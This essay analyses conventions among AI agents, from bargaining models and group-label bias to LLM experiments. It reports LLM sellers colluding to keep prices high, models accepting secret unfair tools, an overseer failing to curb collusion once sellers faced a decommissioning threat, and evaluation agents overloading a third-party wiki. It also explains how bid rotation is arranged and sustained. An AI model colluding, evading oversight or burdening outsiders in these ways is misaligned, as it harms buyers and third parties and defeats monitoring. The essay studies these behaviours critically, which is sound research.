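Suppose a Gold agent's last ten Blue partners asked for 30 six times, 50 twice and 70 twice. Against those partners, the Gold agent would have earned an average of 42 points by asking for 70, 40 by asking for 50 and 30 by asking for 30, so it asks for 70. Its partners remember such requests, which makes similar requests more likely, much as in adaptive play.

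Eventually, all the Golds may ask Blues for 70 while all the Blues ask Golds for 30. This wastes no points, and a Blue agent that asked a Gold for 50 would get nothing. The Blues can still divide the points equally among themselves, because they have learned to yield only to Golds.

### Why a minority may end up yielding

The philosophers Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that a smaller group can be at a disadvantage in such models simply because it is smaller. If Blues make up 10% of a large population and partners meet at random, nine in ten of a Blue agent's partners are Gold, but only one in ten of a Gold agent's partners is Blue. Each Blue agent therefore gains experience with the other group nine times as fast as each Gold agent does. The Blues adapt first to whatever the Golds happen to be asking for, and the Golds later adapt to the Blues' changed behavior.

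In the extreme case, the Golds don't change while the Blues learn. If every initial mix of Gold requests is equally likely, the Blues' best reply is 50 in about 46% of cases, 30 in 33% and 70 in 21%. The Blues are more likely to learn to request 30 than 70 because only a request for 30 is always safe. Once they request 30, the Golds' best reply is to request 70. With other payoffs, learning faster can help the minority instead.

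Homophily, a tendency to deal mainly with one's own kind, makes both groups learn about each other more slowly but doesn't remove this imbalance. Every mixed meeting gives one Blue and one Gold agent some experience of the other group. If there are nine times as many Golds, the average Blue has nine times as many mixed meetings as the average Gold, however rare these meetings are.

Language models may tend to cluster with similar agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert cite earlier work in which networks of language-model agents clustered by political orientation and religion. Their own results suggest that tighter clusters tend to preserve different conventions and leave the agents between them worse off.

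### Labels, history and language models

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models treat others according to arbitrary labels. In the basic version, eight agents belonged to two groups with names such as Circle and Square. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Then it made a similar division in which it could also keep points for itself.

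With no history, the label usually had a small effect. A typical agent gave its own group's member about 2 points more than the outsider. The ten rounds of history added another 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

To find out what the agents had learned, Chen gave them invented histories. The figures below are the points an agent then gave to the member of its own group, minus those it gave to the outsider. In the histories for the last column, both groups had favoured their own members, but this member had been stingy to the agent and this outsider had been generous.

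| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy member, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Most of the models followed the pattern they had seen. They favoured the other group when their own group had done so, which resembles the Blues' side of the bargaining model. Opus 5.5 was an exception. It copied generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards its own group. The last column shows that stronger models could set the group pattern aside for someone with a good personal record. That might help break down an unequal convention if agents can recognise individuals.

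When Chen supplied no invented history, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. It started fairly, so it encountered only fair behaviour and kept splitting evenly. But it followed a lopsided history when Chen supplied one, so its fairness seems to have depended on how the game began.

Chen also uses these results to answer the data-leakage objection. An agent reciting textbook findings about group bias would favour its own group, even if that group had previously favoured outsiders. That the agents instead followed their group in favouring outsiders is strong evidence that they responded to the history they were given. But Chen wrote that history, so the experiment can't show that groups would arrive at such an unequal pattern themselves.

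In smaller models, the effect also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt used plain prose, ten rounds of history no longer increased GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism.

When three GPT-4.1 mini agents faced a group of nine, history increased favouritism by 5.8 points among the three and 4.3 points among the nine. These experiments don't test the minority disadvantage in the bargaining model, because the recipients had no say in the division and nobody risked getting nothing by asking for too much. The agents therefore lacked the main reason Blues have to yield.

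In another experiment, inequality tended to shrink. Chen gave three groups of agents different amounts of wealth and let every agent see the amounts. Over ten rounds, the poorest group gained more than the richest with 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, partly because poor agents favoured their own group more strongly. When Chen hid the wealth figures, this redistribution disappeared.

Labels can also make it harder for groups to agree at all. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups had to elect a leader, sometimes with labels showing each agent's model family. With labels, they needed 1.4 times as many rounds, and the success rate was 4% lower in groups of nine and 14% lower in groups of 12.

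### What newcomers inherit

A convention can outlast the agents that started it if newcomers learn to follow it. The reinforcement learners in Chicken Coop learned by trial and error, while language models can learn a convention by reading a record of past behaviour.

Chen introduced strangers who had a group label but no history with anyone. In 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, earlier rounds made agents favour strangers from their own group, based on the label alone.

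Chen also tested what happened when an agent moved to another group. Agents from 14 of the 15 models immediately followed the convention, favouring strangers from their new group over strangers from the old one. But in 11 models, members of the new group gave an established member about 9 points and the newcomer about 1.

The contest's organisers tested newcomers differently, by placing submitted agents in a minority among players with an existing strategy. Smith and colleagues intended this to test whether an agent could adapt to the others' ways of cooperating, not whether it would accept a bad deal because others with the same label had accepted it.

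Experimenters could test that by having language models play the game with requests of 30, 50 and 70. Once the Golds regularly got 70, the experimenters could replace the agents one at a time and give each newcomer a Blue or Gold tag at random. If newcomers with a Blue tag asked Golds for 30 from their first meeting, they would have inherited the disadvantage without having lost a dispute.

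## Costs to people and agents outside the convention

When two agents take turns, a third party can end up paying more. Suppose a buyer offers a contract every month and two suppliers bid for it. The work costs either supplier 60, the buyer will pay up to 100, and the lower bid wins. If A bids 90, B can win with 89, and A can then win with 88, so competition pushes the price towards 60. If the suppliers take turns winning instead, the one whose turn it is bids 100 and the other bids more or stays out. The winner makes 40, so each supplier averages 20 per contract, and the buyer pays 40 more than it would at a price of 60.

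This arrangement scores perfectly on any measure that covers only the suppliers, because they earn the same amount and win in alternate months. Adding the buyer to the total doesn't reveal the problem either. The work is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 60 to do, so the three parties gain 40 in total whatever the price, and rotation only moves that 40 from the buyer to the suppliers.

The suppliers have a conflict of preference, since each wants to be the one that wins. They could settle it in several ways:

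| Arrangement | Who wins | Average profit per contract, A and B | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Whoever bids lower | about 0 and 0 | about 60 |
| Turn-taking | A and B alternately | 20 and 20 | 100 |
| Deference | Always A | 40 and 0 | 100 |
| Fixed price | Both bid 100 and the buyer picks at random | 20 and 20 | 100 |
| Market division | A in the north, B in the south | 20 and 20, if the regions are equal | 100 |

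How evenly the suppliers share the contracts makes no difference to the buyer, who pays 100 under every arrangement except competition.

Unlike alternation in the Battle of the Sexes, this rotation needs a threat to sustain it. In A's month, B could bid 99 and make 39. If that ended the arrangement and the price fell to 60 for good, B would lose the 40 it was due next month and every second month after that. B does better by waiting only if it values a point next month at more than about 61% of a point now. The buyer is better off if the threat fails, though the suppliers want it to work.

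### Bid rotation and the law

In bid rotation, bidders take turns submitting the lowest bid. Inside Government Contracts, a legal blog, lists it among four common bid-rigging schemes that the US Justice Department recognises. Another is complementary bidding, in which the intended losers submit inflated or inadequate bids to make the contest look real. In a third, bid suppression, a competitor does not bid or withdraws its bid, perhaps in return for a subcontract.

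An executive named Rollins pleaded guilty to a seven-year bid-rigging scheme that harmed what is now the Department of War. According to the Justice Department, the conspirators agreed in advance who would submit the lowest price and told one another how to price the losing "cover" bids. Rollins admitted that about $8.47 million of commerce was attributable to him. Bidders who take turns winning also have to choose each winner beforehand and price the other bids around it, though the same method works when the winner stays the same.

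The volume of commerce isn't the same as the victim's loss. The Justice Department did give a figure for the loss in a separate case, where it said a bid-rigging and fraud scheme caused the US Air Force to overpay by more than $37 million.

Daniel Glad, who leads US criminal antitrust enforcement, set out the official position in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. Competitors who agree to rig bids, fix prices or allocate markets can face criminal charges, even if they use software to carry out the agreement. Prosecutors still have to prove an agreement, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against such conspiracies, requires a "meeting of the minds".

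That requirement is hard to apply to conventions, which can form without any agreement. Two bidding agents might each notice that the other stays out after winning, and start to expect it. The buyer would pay the same extra 40 as if the suppliers' managers had met and agreed to take turns, but a prosecutor would find it much harder to show an agreement.

Glad argues that intent follows the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it. On this view, a manager who sends an agent to coordinate with a rival's agent is responsible, because the manager knowingly used it to do something unlawful. The case is harder if an owner told an agent only to make money and never learned how it did so. Glad warned companies that "The model did it" is not compliance, but also said that the speech did not preview a theory for bringing charges.

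Courts have so far dealt mainly with software that several competitors share. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, a federal court in Seattle let a price-fixing claim go ahead in December 2024 under the strict rule that lets courts condemn an agreement without studying the market in detail. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves.

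In November 2025, the Justice Department settled a civil case with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage may use only rental data at least 12 months old, may not report rents for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms stop landlords from pooling recent private information, but they would do little about agents that respond to each other's public prices, as agents did in several of the experiments below.

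The law firm A&O Shearman points out that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to the use of pricing algorithms. A 2015 prosecution involving them ended in a plea deal, and the US Department of Justice considered criminal charges over rental software but brought a civil case instead.

### Taking turns to offer discounts

Kang tested language models on a form of turn-taking between sellers, based on a 1990 model by Rajiv Lal. In Lal's model, two national brands have loyal customers and compete with a local brand for shoppers who have little loyalty to anyone. The national brands want to charge their loyal customers a high regular price, but they need promotions to keep the other shoppers. By promoting in alternate periods, each can charge the high price in one period and compete for the less loyal shoppers in the next.

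Kang reduced this to a game between the two national brands, in which each chooses a regular price, a promotion or a very low price-war price:

| Moves | First seller | Second seller |
|---|---|---|
| First promotes, second charges the regular price | 4 | −1 |
| Both promote | 0 | 0 |
| Both start a price war | −2 | −2 |

If the sellers alternate, each averages 1.5 points a round. The seller whose turn it is to hold back has a reason to cheat, because promoting too would raise its payoff from −1 to 0. Under the rule Kang studied, the sellers respond to a broken turn with two rounds of price war, then resume alternating.

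The price war makes the rotation easier to sustain. If both sellers responded to a broken turn by promoting forever, the rotation would hold only if they valued a point next round at 25% or more of a point now. With the two-round price war, Kang calculates that the threshold is about 16%.

Copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played this game in the same three ways as they had played the Battle of the Sexes. Here the prompt named alternation as the pattern to expect, so again the agents did not have to devise it. These are the shares of rounds 190 to 200 in which the pair followed it:

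| | Direct choice | Predict-then-act | Strategy inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Payoffs unknown | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |

When the payoffs were known, the direct and predict-then-act agents still scored 100% on a looser measure that also counted rounds in which both sellers promoted. Most likely both sellers promoted every time and earned nothing, which is the competitive outcome. Unlike in the Battle of the Sexes, short-sightedness is a good explanation here, because an agent that thinks only about the current round will always promote when it expects its rival to.

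The strategy-inferring agents settle into a cartel, and Kang labels their two alternating strategies "cartel_phase0" and "cartel_phase1" in the appendix. Kang presents their success as a sign that AI agents can reach stable, predictable behaviour. But an agent that can infer a partner's strategy and plan ahead is reliable at maintaining a cartel, just as it would be at sharing a laboratory machine.

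The experiment can't show whom the cartel would harm. Customers and the local brand were part of Lal's story, but they aren't players in Kang's game, so what happens to them doesn't affect the scores. Suppose the regular price is 10 and the promotional price is 7. When both brands always promote, everyone pays 7. When they alternate, a shopper who always buys the cheaper brand still pays 7, but a loyal customer who buys every period pays 8.50 on average. The local brand might gain or lose, depending on how many shoppers it can attract. To measure harm, the game would have to track each of these groups.

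### Keeping prices high together

Other agents have raised prices without taking turns. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents price rival products for 300 periods. In each period, each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next decision, and then set a price. The agents could not send messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention cooperating or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

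The main experiment used GPT-4 with two versions of the prompt. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices settled above the competitive level with both prompts, and were higher with the first, where profits came close to those of a single company that owned both products. In a rerun in February 2026, GPT-5.2 also kept prices high. These are average prices over the last 50 periods, for a product that costs 1 to make:

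| | Price |
|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1.47 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.689 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt, told that earlier profit is better | 1.685 |
| GPT-5.2, profitability prompt | 1.79 |
| One company owning both products | 1.92 |

Customers of the GPT-5.2 sellers paid about 22% more than the competitive price. Both sellers charged high prices rather than taking turns. Neither had to give way, because their products differed enough for both to make sales in every period.

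The agents' notes suggest one reason for it. In some, the agents wrote that they wanted to avoid price wars, so Fish and colleagues rewound the games to earlier points, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence expressing that wish, and let it choose again. Its prices rose by about 0.04 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. These experiments changed the agent's other notes too, but since the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects, their content probably mattered.

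Fear of retaliation is probably not the whole explanation, and the agents may simply be reluctant to cut prices. With the profitability prompt, a 10-cent price cut by one seller predicted a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next period, and with the undercutting prompt the response was even smaller. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits also barely changed the price, although players who care less about the future should find it harder to sustain collusion.

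A shop owner could end up with a colluding agent without wanting one. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion, and the answer was no.

In one auction experiment, two agents could have taken turns winning. They bid repeatedly for a single item that both valued equally, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. At the competitive equilibrium, both bid the full value and make no profit. When the prompt emphasised that lower bids mean lower payments, each agent's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value, which left the auctioneer with about 77%. When the prompt emphasised that higher bids win more often, the auctioneer kept nearly everything.

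Average profits don't show how the bidders divided the wins. Profits would be the same whether the agents took turns winning at a low price or both bid the same low amount and let the random tie-break decide. Fish and colleagues report low bids but do not report a rotation. The order of the winners would show whether the agents took turns, and the alternation measures developed for the Honey-Jar Game could score it.

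### When sellers can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five buyers and five sellers traded lots of metal over 30 rounds. Each agent could trade at most one lot per round. A lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90. In most of the experiments, all the agents ran on GPT-4.1. In some sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round over a private channel.

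Sellers who could talk asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. In other sessions, the experimenters added an overseer that read the messages, a note from the chief executive demanding healthy profit margins, or both. The last two columns below are rough estimates, which assume that every trade took place at the average price:

| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots traded | Buyers' total gain |
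|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 | 79 | 980 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 | 43 | 410 |
| Messages and overseer | 86.24 | 365 | 58 | 800 |
| Messages and executive's note | 96.26 | 378 | 23 | 90 |
| Messages, overseer and executive's note | 96.16 | 450 | 28 | 110 |

Talking seems to have hurt both sides. The sellers got more for each lot but sold far fewer, so their total profit fell by about a quarter, while the buyers lost more than half of their gains. Unlike the contract rotation, this arrangement reduced total value as well as redistributing it. The difference between talking and silence is uncertain because there were only ten sessions of each kind and the results varied widely. The effect of the executive's note on prices is much clearer.

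The overseer brought prices back below 90 when the sellers were under no special pressure. When the executive threatened in a note to decommission sellers with poor margins, the overseer made almost no difference to the price. The sellers had been warned that they might lose their licences for colluding. If the overseer ever gave their messages its highest collusion score, every seller was permanently limited to messages of five characters.

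Agrawal and colleagues document aligned pricing but no sign of the sellers taking turns. All five could sell in the same round, so high prices did not require anyone to sit out a round. The sellers could have taken turns making the few sales that occurred at those prices, but the averages don't show which seller made each sale.

Agents can also divide a market, which Agrawal and colleagues describe as allocating customers, products or regions so that each agent has a monopoly over its share. They cite a 2024 study of language models by Lin and colleagues. Fish and colleagues cite work in which Q-learners bidding for several items ended up dividing them and profited. Each bidder defers to the other on part of the market, so neither has to track whose turn it is. This may make division easier than rotation for simple learners, which often failed to alternate in the Honey-Jar Game.

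### Secret alliances

An agent might also be offered a tool for gaining at others' expense. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) put models into four-player games and offered one model a secret tool to share with a partner. One tool was a private message channel, and the other supplied strategic hints. The researchers stated in the offer that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and both partners were free to refuse.

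Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging that the tools were unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the offer didn't mention unfairness, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the tools when the wording was neutral.

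Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout. That is easy to defend when the offer is explicit about harm to other players, but less so under neutral wording, since a private channel has many honest uses and a model may not infer that others lack one. The result still matters for bidding agents, because an agent that refuses to "rig bids" might agree to "schedule" them, although the study did not test this.

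The researchers had four small open models play two games with the tools. In one, players bluff about their cards and the next player can challenge the bluff. The hints told partners to let each other's suspected bluffs pass and to challenge the other two players instead. In the other, players gather apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Alliances left persistent score gaps between members and outsiders, and rewards became less equal.

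Each partner in the card game deferred to the other in a situation where it would have challenged an outsider, but the two were not taking turns. Their arrangement could look mutual to them. The outsiders did not know the convention existed, so they would have had no way of knowing why only they kept getting caught. The Blues in the bargaining model at least took part in the convention that disadvantaged them.

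### Millions of requests to somebody else's wiki

Outside the laboratory, agents have burdened a third party with no apparent aim of taking anything from it. Between 24 May and 2 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation used a public wiki to coordinate their work on research questions. The wiki had served German-speaking software developers for about 25 years. OpenAI acknowledged the incident in early September, and *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructed it from the wiki's archive and the operator's request log.

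The agents settled on shared report formats within a day. Lütje found that four proposed naming schemes failed within hours, while a format built from elements of the agents' common task prompt spread. That format looks like a focal point, since every agent had the prompt and could expect the others to have it too. The agents had no obvious reason to prefer one format over another, so they formed a convention without a clear conflict of preference and without taking turns.

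The archive contains 14,591 revisions across 4,579 pages. The operator's four-month log records about 2.7 million content requests and 1.6 million searches. These figures describe the load on the wiki rather than the cost to its operator. Isolating the agents' share would also require subtracting the wiki's ordinary traffic.

The agents may not have gained much in return. Among 510 groups whose progress Lütje could trace, those that coordinated more did not reliably get further. The traces are incomplete and don't show whether the answers were correct, so coordination might have helped in ways they don't record. But the operator bore the burden whether or not it helped, and had no part in choosing the format, the place or the number of visits.

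Deployed pricing agents are harder to study because their owners keep the details private. Fish and colleagues note that several airlines and Xianyu, a large Chinese second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. They also cite research in which markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. This is weak evidence of collusion, because better pricing could raise a company's markups without any coordination with rivals. For stronger evidence, they point to a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which language models colluded through the communication available to them, but this was a test and not a real market.

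### When outsiders gain

Some conventions help people who had no part in them. When Mori and Johnson's agents competed for electricity, four agents sharing two units could have avoided every overload by taking turns in pairs. If an overload also cut the power to nearby houses, that rotation would benefit the residents as much as the agents.

Comparing what happens to outsiders with and without a convention shows whether it harms them. The comparison has to cover outsiders separately, because a total for everyone would completely hide the buyer's loss in the supplier example. It also has to specify what "without a convention" means, because the answer can depend on that.

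The third team at the laboratory can use the machine only at night. Suppose that whenever A and B clash during the day, both their jobs run into the night and leave no room for anyone else. If A and B had no convention and kept randomising with the payoffs of 10 and 7, their bookings would fail on 52% of days, and the third team would lose about half its nights. If A and B take turns, the third team gets every night. This is better for the third team than no convention, but worse than a rotation that includes all three teams, because it never gets a daytime slot.

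The same convention can also help one outsider and harm another. Suppose a third supplier in the contract example has costs of 70. It cannot win when the price is near 60, but it can undercut a pair that takes turns bidding 100. The rotation gives this supplier a chance to win while costing the buyer money, though the buyer loses less if the new supplier brings the price down.

Experimenters could let the same bidding agents meet repeatedly in some auctions, and in others replace the opponent each round and hide the history so that no rotation can form. If they assigned agents to the two conditions at random, a higher price when the same agents kept meeting would be good evidence that repeated contact had cost the buyer money. A record of who won each auction would show whether the agents had rotated, divided the items or just bid low.

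Nobody can rerun a real market in this way, so researchers compare similar markets instead. Kang cites Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, which linked algorithmic pricing to higher margins in concentrated markets. Buyers can also look for patterns in their own records. Glad argues that software makes this easier, because every automated bid and query to a pricing assistant leaves a record.

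A perfect alternation score is a sign of fairness among agents sharing a machine, but among suppliers it would give a buyer reason to look for collusion. It would not prove collusion, since two small, honest suppliers can alternate because each may be too busy with the contract it has just won to bid for the next one. The buyer would also have to check whether the price had stayed well above the suppliers' costs.
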